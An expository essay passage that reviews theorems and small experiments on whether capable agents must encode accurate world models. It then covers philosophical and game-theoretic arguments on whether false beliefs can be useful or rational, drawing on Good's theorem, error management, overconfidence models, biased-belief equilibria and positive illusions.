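We can give the agent goals made up of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. We can also join such sequences with "or", so that completing either one counts as success. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's policy involves no randomness, but assume nothing about its training, internal design or the coherence of its preferences.

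They prove that an observer who knows only the policy can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch 70% of the time, and we want to recover this number from the agent's choices. We ask it to pull the lever 10 times and get the hatch to open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these two results.

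| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than r |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most r |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

As we raise r, a perfect agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" at 7, so we can infer that the hatch opens about 7 times in 10. An imperfect agent can make mistakes only where the two results are about equally likely. It still has to switch at 7 if its failure rate is 0.1, but it could switch at 6, 7 or 8 if its failure rate is 0.5. More pulls give a more precise estimate, so the error bound shrinks as the depth grows.

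For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the bound works out as follows.

| Goal depth | Largest error, failure rate 0.1 | Largest error, failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate can't be off by more than 0.5, so the bound rules nothing out at depth 2. At depth 101, the choices of an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reveal the probability to within 0.07. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode an accurate model if it can do so on long enough goals.

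Savage's method recovers an agent's own credences, whether or not they are accurate. Richens and colleagues recover the real probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds. They note that if we instead assume that it does nearly as well as possible *by its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, whether it is true or false. So choices that are good by the agent's own model reveal what it believes about the world, but the procedure shows that those beliefs are accurate only if the agent also succeeds over a wide range of goals.

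The assumption about success is demanding because the agent must stay within the failure rate for every goal up to the given depth, although the proof needs only a smaller set of either-or goals. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of their method on agents that violated the assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 acts, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The environment was tiny, but the experiment suggests that good average performance can be enough for the method to work.

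### Agents that care only about the next step

Their second theorem covers agents whose goals depend only on what happens immediately after their first act. Such an agent can be perfect at all of these goals while its choices put no limit on any transition probability. It needs to know which act is most likely to bring about the result, but not how likely that is. For example, the agent that chose A over B would make the same choice whether A succeeded with probability 0.9 or 0.61.

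An agent needs an accurate model when it has to get many different comparisons right. Long goals are one way to supply these comparisons, but an agent can also face them without planning ahead. For example, the choice between betting on rain and betting on a bag of balls revealed a precise credence without any planning. The repeated pulls of the lever serve much the same purpose as the bag, since they let us ask whether the hatch opens more than a chosen number of times.

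Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a result that supports this reading. If an agent bets only on whether events are more likely than not, its choices may be the same when an event's probability is 0.6 as when it is 0.9, so we can't recover the probability even from perfect bets. Nayebi then lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, at K evenly spaced chances. If its average shortfall from the best possible success rate is d, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

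$$2d + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

With 10 lotteries and an average shortfall of 1%, this is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.15. The 2 in the formula arises as it does in Schervish's result, where the average loss across evenly spread thresholds is half the squared error.

### Random choices, hidden states and memory

Richens and colleagues left open whether an agent could avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that it can't if its failure rate is below one half. The theorem needs this limit because an agent that tossed a coin between the two results in every either-or goal would achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the hatch.

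Cifuentes also found simpler goals that reveal the probabilities of an agent that doesn't randomize. We could ask the agent either to have the hatch open several times in a row or to have it fail to open on a single try. If the hatch opens 70% of the time, a perfect agent prefers three openings in a row to one failure, because 0.7³ is about 0.34 and the chance of a failure is 0.3. It prefers one failure to four openings in a row, because 0.7⁴ is about 0.24. From these two choices, we can infer that the hatch opens between 68% and 72% of the time.

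Cifuentes proves that the theorem also holds for agents that can't see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same. Such an agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the lever and pull it, and with no deadline it will do this as often as the goal requires. It needs to know the hatch's probability only for its first move, when it commits to one of the two results.

Success here depends on the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if goals are set in terms of what the agent observes. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the hidden states. He also thinks a penalty for taking too long could make the result false.

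Agents with a limited view often need memory, and Nayebi proves a minimum for how much they must remember. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent that remembers no difference between them must bet the same way after both, so it wins half the time on average when it could have won 90% of the time. An agent that does nearly as well as possible must therefore distinguish the two histories in its memory.

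In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to an agent that must work out which environment it is in. They prove that if two environments require different acts in the same state, an agent that does well in both must remember something that distinguishes them when it reaches that state. If the same acts work in both, the agent can confuse them without doing worse.

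To illustrate this, they built a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork, with the agent's goal at the end of the upper or lower arm. In one environment, the "up" and "down" controls were swapped. The agents weren't told which environment they were in, and could find out only by trying an arm.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Memory of recent positions and acts | 88% |
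| Recurrent network that sees positions | 75% |
| Recurrent network that sees positions and acts | 78% |
| No memory, but told the environment | 100% |

The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have got by guessing, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the environment from each agent's internal state. On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. After the agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, it was right 97% to 100% of the time, but it stayed at 50% for the agent without memory.

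Knowledge doesn't explain every difference in these results. A recurrent network that was told the environment also succeeded only 78% of the time, so some of the failures must have come from how the networks learned to act. Okcu and colleagues tried to measure this gap between belief and action.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model can perform very well on its usual task with a badly wrong picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to give turn-by-turn directions based on taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always found a valid route. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that the directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over other streets at impossible angles. Closing about 1% of the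 streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

The theorems should lead us to expect this. The networks did well on ordinary journeys, for which a false map was good enough. Detours were like the third act at the start of this section, because they required knowledge that ordinary journeys had never tested. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks trained on random routes learned more accurate maps than those trained on efficient ones, perhaps because the random routes included more of the turns a driver could take.

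Later work found both accurate and inaccurate models. In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets well, but when they adapted it to predict the forces between them, the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. But the agents that Richens and colleagues trained on random experience did encode accurate transition probabilities, as did some of those at the fork. These results show that good predictions don't guarantee an accurate model. They don't show how accurate the models in today's much larger systems are, because all of these were small networks trained for a particular experiment.

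### Information, belief and rare events

An agent whose choices contain an accurate model does not necessarily have accurate beliefs. Richens and colleagues prove that we can calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's policy, but they don't claim that the agent uses those probabilities to plan or knows them in any deeper sense. Suppose someone wrote a huge book that listed the best act for every goal in every situation. We could recover the hatch's 70% by looking up the either-or goals, even though a book has no beliefs.

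This limits what the theorems can establish about rational false belief. They show that an agent with wide-ranging success must contain accurate information in some form, but they do not rule out an agent whose explicit beliefs are false and whose habits make up for it. For example, a driver could sincerely hold an absurd theory of friction and still brake in time for every bend.

An accurate set of transition probabilities can also leave out causes. Suppose a machine's alarm and its warning light always come on together. An agent can use either one to predict a breakdown without knowing which one triggers the other. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to know this to pursue any goal in an unchanging environment. But if somebody disconnected the alarm, the agent would need to know it to predict whether the light would still come on. Adapting to a changed environment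 therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

The error bound is also much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest error is about 0.005, which allows the agent to treat the event as impossible or as more than five times as likely as it is. The bound guarantees an estimate within 10% of the true probability only if the agent can handle goals with about 222,000 sub-goals.

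The driver at the blind crossing has one chance in a hundred of meeting a car, and speeding through makes sense only if the chance is below about one in a thousand. At the same depth and failure rate, the bound allows any estimate from 0 to about 0.025, so he could satisfy it while being certain that the road is clear. His failure rate wouldn't reveal the mistake either. In the theorem, each goal is either achieved or not, so a crash counts the same as a late arrival, and a driver who speeds through every time still succeeds 99% of the time.

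## Whether a false belief can be worth having

The driver who is certain that the blind crossing is clear crosses safely 99 times in 100, but he would do better if he could see round the corner. Good's 1967 theorem about free information generalizes this by showing that an agent can't expect to lose by looking. It is therefore hard to see how she could gain from a false belief that evidence would correct. But the most promising cases for false belief are ones in which the theorem's assumptions fail.

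### Why free evidence is worth having

Suppose a bet pays 10 or costs 10, and an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each result. Taking the bet and refusing it both have an expected value of 0. If a perfectly reliable test could tell her the result in advance, she would take the bet only when it was going to pay. Her expected gain before paying for the test would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she shouldn't buy the test if it costs more than 5.

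The proof compares two averages. Let the possible test results be E₁, E₂ and so on, and let EU(A | E) be the expected utility of act A after she has learned E. Then

$$\max_A \sum_k Cr(E_k)\, EU(A \mid E_k) \;\le\; \sum_k Cr(E_k)\, \max_A EU(A \mid E_k)$$

On the left she chooses now, so she has to pick one act for all results. On the right she looks first and picks the best act for each result. Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the right side can't be smaller because the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

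The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the test shows. Suppose her credence in winning is 0.9, so the bet is worth 8. A perfect test would raise the expected value to 9. A test that is right only 80% of the time would add nothing, because even if it predicted a loss, her credence in winning would be 0.69 and she would still bet.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good wanted to answer a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should use everything she knows about it, when a probability based on half of her evidence is correct given that half. Frank Ramsey had sketched a proof similar to Good's in the 1920s, and Savage published one in 1954. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave two related arguments in 1931. One of them concerns what a person actually wins over many bets, and assumes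 that her credences match the real frequencies. Good's theorem doesn't need that assumption, but it only shows what an agent should expect given her own credences. If those are badly wrong, more evidence may lead her to a worse choice.

The evidence doesn't have to make her certain of anything. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem holds as long as she trusts the credences she is going to form. This means, for example, that her current credence in winning, on the supposition that it will become 0.8, must be 0.8. She might form the new credence just by thinking the matter over, provided the thinking takes no time or effort she needs for something else.

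### When looking does harm

Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. The evidence must be free, and gathering it must not change what the agent's acts lead to. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it will light because he lit it earlier to check, but the test used it up. The agent must also be certain that she will update correctly and then choose well. She should refuse free evidence if she expects somebody to put a worm in her brain that makes her believe the opposite of whatever she sees, or if she always picks the worst option.

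Some of Schwarz's counterexamples don't involve any irrationality. In one, you would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but not if you first read a plot summary that revealed the culprit. In another, a psychologist puts $1 in either a black box or a white one, whichever she thinks you would pick without a hint. Someone who saw what she did slips you a note naming the box, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you don't read it, you can expect your natural choice to get you the dollar. If you do read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings are only 90 cents.

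These are reasons to stay ignorant, which is different from believing something false. The reader who skips the plot summary can still have accurate credences about the murderer. A false belief is worth having only if it benefits the agent in a way that neither accurate credences nor ignorance could.

### Sticks and snakes

A woman walking in a forest sees something long and dark on the path. It is probably a stick, but mistaking a snake for a stick is much worse than the reverse. Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue in *The Paranoid Optimist* that when one kind of error has done more harm than another over evolutionary history, selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. They call this error management theory and use it to explain many biases in human thinking. The theory may seem to imply that evolution gave people useful false beliefs about snakes.

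McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, reply that an agent can be biased towards the less harmful error without a biased belief. Suppose the woman loses 1 unit by making an unnecessary detour and 99 by treading on a snake. If p is her credence that it is a snake, her expected loss is 99p if she walks on and 1 − p if she goes round, so she should go round if p is above 0.01. In general, if one error is z times as harmful as the other, the threshold for avoiding the more harmful one is 1/(1 + z). With an accurate credence of 0.02, she will go round every time, and the detour will be unnecessary on 98 occasions out of 100.

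An exaggerated belief would only make her choices worse. Suppose the true chance of a snake is 0.005. Walking on then has an expected loss of about 0.5, compared with 1 for the detour, so it is the better choice. If she inflates the chance to 0.05, she will take the detour, because she has allowed for the danger twice.

McKay and Efferson trace the confusion to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, the woman believes there is a snake, although she would bet at even odds that it is a stick.

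The theory makes a new claim only if something prevents people from having accurate beliefs, for example because the necessary brain circuits would take too many resources to run. When something noisy is approaching, it is best to estimate its arrival correctly and get ready early. But if the estimate has to be wrong, too early is better than too late. McKay and Efferson point out that Haselton and Nettle never mention this assumption, which makes the case for bias depend on the resources that computation requires.

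Evidence that separates biased beliefs from cautious choices is hard to get. In one experiment, people predicted hits and misses as though they came in streaks, though each was as random as a coin toss. But every way of guessing a coin toss does equally well, so participants might have guessed in streaks even if they knew the outcomes were random. McKay and Efferson suggest alternating two coins, one biased towards heads and the other towards tails, so that anyone who expected streaks would do worse. They find other results more persuasive. Male observers of conversations between strangers saw more sexual interest in the women than female observers of the same conversations did. Even here, different past experience could in principle justify the difference.

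Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tested both explanations with a model and an experiment. When one error led to a larger loss, participants made it less often and made the other more often, as expected utility theory predicts. The researchers also tried to trigger a supposed bias towards seeing an agent behind events, but this had no detectable effect on choices. However, they tested only one bias and one way of triggering it, and their model suggests that the effects of a biased belief may be hard to detect even when the belief exists.

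### Overconfidence in a contest

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, offer a model in which a false belief about oneself seems to serve an individual better than a true one. Two individuals can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one wins the prize. Each knows her own strength but misjudges the other's, and claims the prize if she thinks she is stronger.

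Suppose everyone sees a rival as either 2 points stronger or 2 points weaker than the rival really is, with equal probability. The table shows how a contestant with a strength of 10 does against two unbiased rivals, depending on whether she sees herself correctly or overrates herself by 2 points.

| | Rival of strength 9 | Rival of strength 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's apparent strength | 7 or 11 | 11 or 15 |
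| If she sees herself as 10, she claims | Half the time | Never |
| If she sees herself as 12, she claims | Always | Half the time |
| Average value of each extra claim | r − c/2 | −c |

The rival with a strength of 9 sees her as 8 or 12, so fights back only half the time and loses those fights. The rival with a strength of 13 always fights and wins. Against rivals outside these ranges of strength, overconfidence makes no difference. If both kinds of rival are equally common, overconfidence benefits her on average when r − c/2 is more than c, that is, when the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight. With a prize of 10 and a cost of 4, an extra claim gains her an average of 8 against the weaker rival and loses her 4 against the stronger one.

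Johnson and Fowler found the same threshold. Above it, a population is stable only if everyone is overconfident by exactly the size of the usual error. If errors instead follow a bell curve, overconfidence wins when the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the loss from a fight, and underconfidence wins below that. An unbiased population is stable only at the exact boundary. Greater uncertainty about rivals favours a greater bias in either direction.

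But the unbiased contestant does badly because of her rule for claiming, not because of her accurate view of herself. When a rival looks like an 11, she could reason that the rival is equally likely to be a 9 or a 13. With a prize of 10 and a cost of 4, claiming is then worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, so she should claim even though she looks weaker. She would then make the same claims as the overconfident contestant without holding any false beliefs. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their overconfident individuals act as if they had calculated the value of a risky choice, and they defend the bias as a shortcut that takes less thought. That defence again supports the bounded view, but it doesn't give someone who can do the calculation any reason to overrate herself.

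### Beliefs that other people respond to

Nobody in Johnson and Fowler's model can see that a rival is overconfident, so the bias can't work as a bluff. If others can see a false belief, it can have an effect that careful calculation can't. Information can also be harmful in such games. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that Good's guarantee fails when an agent's acts change the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about.

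*Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) gives an example with two competing firms. Suppose Nora and Omar both sell spring water, which costs them nothing to produce. If Nora produces a quantity a and Omar produces b, the price is 1 − a − b. Each earns the most by producing half of what the other leaves of the market, so Nora's best quantity is (1 − b)/2. If both have accurate beliefs, they each produce 1/3 and earn 1/9, or about 0.111.

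Now suppose that Nora is convinced, whatever she sees, that Omar will produce nothing. She produces 1/2. Omar knows what she will do, so he cuts his output to 1/4. The price is 1/4, and Nora earns 0.125 to Omar's 0.0625. Her belief is false, but she earns more than she would with a true one.

She gains because the belief commits her to producing 1/2. If she knew that Omar was producing 1/4, she would want to cut her output to 3/8, which would earn her 0.141 if he didn't react. But Omar would expect her to cut it, so he would have no reason to leave her so much of the market, and they would end up back at 1/3 each. If Omar also held the same false belief about her, they would both produce 1/2, the price would fall to zero, and neither would earn anything.

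In a biased-belief equilibrium, each player chooses the best reply to what he believes the other is doing, and, roughly, neither could do better by distorting his beliefs in a different way. Nora's fixed belief and Omar's accurate ones form an equilibrium of this kind. In many games, false beliefs can also help both players. Imagine two shops at opposite ends of a street, with 100 customers spread evenly between them who will each buy from one shop or the other. Walking the whole street costs a customer 10. With accurate beliefs, each shop charges 10 and earns 500. If each owner thinks that the other is charging 20, the best reply is 15, and when both charge 15 they earn 750. (The customers would prefer accurate shopkeepers.)

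An owner with accurate beliefs might be tempted to cut her price to 12.5 and earn 781, so Heller and Winter's equilibrium needs a second distortion. Each owner ignores good news about the other's price but overreacts to bad news, so she mistakes a small cut for a huge one and starts a price war. Heller and Winter show that this kind of wishful thinking is stable in many common games, though some less common ones favour pessimism.

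False beliefs don't help in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is best whatever a player believes about the other, so no belief can secure cooperation. In games of pure conflict such as matching pennies, biased beliefs can't change the players' equilibrium payoffs.

False beliefs help only if other people usually notice the bias and the believer cannot give it up. These conditions are demanding for Nora, who expects a price of 1/2 every season and gets 1/4. Heller and Winter don't model how people become committed to such beliefs, but they suggest partisan newspapers, ideologies and personality traits such as narcissism as possible sources. Their theory explains why a false belief might persist if something like this protected it. It gives much less reason to think that a particular person's false belief is profitable.

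### Positive illusions

A belief can also directly affect the person who has it, for instance by cheering her up. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, challenged the view that mental health requires an accurate picture of oneself and the world. They cited evidence that people normally think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. They argued that these illusions help people be happy and care about others. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, defended the theory against the psychologists Colvin and Block.

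McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), looked for false beliefs that would have been adaptive in themselves, rather than as by-products or as cautious policies like the walker's. According to Johnson and Fowler, McKay and Dennett found only one compelling candidate, positive illusions.

In *Self-enhancement and psychological adjustment*, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2019) combined 299 samples totaling 126,916 participants and found that people with unrealistically positive views of themselves tended to be better adjusted, as measured by life satisfaction, mood and depression. But the relationship is weak. *Self‐enhancement and physical health* gives correlations of 0.18 when researchers measured the inflated self-view through people's own evaluations and 0.12 when they used evaluations by peers, which correspond to about 3% and 1% of the variation in adjustment. Dufner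 and colleagues also found that people who exaggerated their competence and drive struck others as more capable but less warm.

A correlation between the illusions and happiness doesn't show that the illusions made anyone happy, since being happy may lead people to think well of themselves. People who describe themselves generously may also describe their lives generously, which would produce a correlation even if the illusions had no effect on happiness.

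An inflated self-view is also hard to separate from a merely positive one. Suppose Petra and Quentin both rate their own intelligence at 8 out of 10, but Petra's is 8 and Quentin's is 5. Rosa's is also 5, and she knows it. If happiness depends only on how highly people rate themselves, Petra and Quentin will be equally happy and Rosa less so. A researcher who compared only Quentin and Rosa would find that Quentin, who has the illusion, was happier, even though Petra is just as happy with an accurate self-view.

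In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) therefore tested six rival hypotheses on data from 2,823 people in five studies. For most measures of adjustment, people with more positive self-views were better adjusted, whether or not those views were accurate. The evidence generally counted against the idea that accurate self-knowledge is best, and against the popular compromise that slight exaggeration is best. So falsehood itself seems to add little, but someone like Quentin can have the high opinion of himself that goes with being well adjusted only by being wrong. If the relationship is causal, a false belief may benefit him a little.

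### Useful beliefs and rational ones

A false belief can be useful without being rational. Suppose Nora has accurate beliefs but hires a manager who is convinced that Omar will never produce anything. Heller and Winter show that one version of their equilibrium is equivalent to a game like this, in which players with accurate beliefs choose biased agents to act for them. The manager's belief is useful to Nora, and hiring the manager is rational for her. Yet the belief contradicts the evidence, and nobody would call it rational just because it makes Nora money.

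The question is harder when one person both chooses the belief and holds it. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of recovering from an illness, but being certain that she will recover would raise that chance to 40%. A pill would make her certain. If the pill has no other effects, taking it seems rational. Philosophers disagree about whether the certainty it produces would also be rational.

Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief. They can agree that the patient should take the pill, because they can distinguish what she should believe from what she should get herself to believe. Her evidence will support a credence of 0.4 at most, so certainty would be irrational however much good it did her.

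Rinard (2018), in *Equal treatment for belief*, rejects this distinction. She thinks the same principles determine what we should do and what we should believe. If we should perform the act with the highest expected value, we should also have the belief with the highest expected value, so the patient should be certain that she will recover. Rinard doesn't expect to convert committed opponents, only to show that the view deserves to be taken seriously. She still thinks that evidence usually gives us a reason to believe something, because true beliefs are so beneficial. *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015) defends Robust Pragmatism, the view that evidence for a belief is never a reason to hold it merely because it is evidence. *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (2024) distinguishes Rinard from more moderate pragmatists, who think that evidence and benefits both count.

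One objection is that people can't believe things at will. Rinard replies that control over belief is a matter of degree. Someone looking at a chair can't help believing it is there, but people can choose which evidence to attend to, or take Pascal's advice and spend time with those who already believe. Many things we do, such as sneezing, are also involuntary, yet we still ask what we should do when we have a choice. Critics also say that someone who wonders whether to believe something can settle the question only by asking whether it is true. Rinard argues that people can believe something for reasons other than evidence.

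Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, objects that practical reasons would not combine properly with other reasons for belief, especially when the reasons are evenly balanced. You may go to either of two restaurants if your reasons for each are equally good, but if the evidence for and against rain is equally good, you should suspend judgment rather than pick a side. A pragmatist who counts both kinds of reason needs a rule that covers both kinds of tie. Rinard's own view may avoid this problem, since it treats evidence as one more practical consideration, but it must then explain why picking a belief about rain seems so much worse than picking a restaurant.

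The evidentialist's distinction also seems useful for judging what the patient does next. Suppose doctors offer her an unpleasant treatment that would raise her chance of recovery by 30 percentage points. If she is certain that she will recover anyway, she has no reason to accept it. If her certainty were rational, refusing would seem rational too, at least if we judge acts by the beliefs it is rational to have. Rinard can answer that a belief's expected value takes into account the bad decisions it would lead to, so a patient who might need the treatment shouldn't be certain in the first place. This reply is reasonable, but it means the patient must work out which decisions her belief will affect before she can tell what to believe.

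### Choosing a safe falsehood

To work out whether the false belief is worth having, the patient needs to know the truth about her illness. Her chance of recovery is 40% with the pill and no treatment, and 60% with an accurate belief and the treatment. She has to compare these figures before she takes the pill, because afterwards the comparison will make no sense to her. If the doctors discover the treatment after she takes the pill, she will no longer have the belief that would have made her want it.

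The forum essay *In Defence of False Beliefs* tries to avoid the problem by separating a belief's effect on decisions from the happiness it brings directly. Gina believes that a benevolent being called Galactus oversees the universe. She works as hard and as sensibly as her sceptical friend Lucius, and she is much happier. If her belief never changes a decision, it does her no harm. But the essay simply stipulates this, and as one commenter pointed out, one could just as easily imagine a miserable Gina and a happy Lucius. Another observed that successful people hold all sorts of absurd beliefs, and that it is very hard to tell whether they succeeded because of these beliefs or in spite of them. It is usually much easier to check whether a belief leads to correct predictions.

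People can hold a useful false belief that they didn't choose, so they don't have to deceive themselves on purpose. Another commenter suggested that evolution may have given people biases that were socially useful. But these biases evolved under past conditions and don't adjust when conditions change. Johnson and Fowler suggest that overconfidence may now do more harm than good in personal violence and war, where conflict has become more damaging. Their model also predicts that overconfidence will be strongest where people understand their rivals least.

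Nora is in a better position because she keeps her accurate beliefs. If Omar stops cutting his output in response to her manager, she can find another one. The patient who takes the pill has no such safeguard unless she first agrees to let her doctor decide about later treatment.
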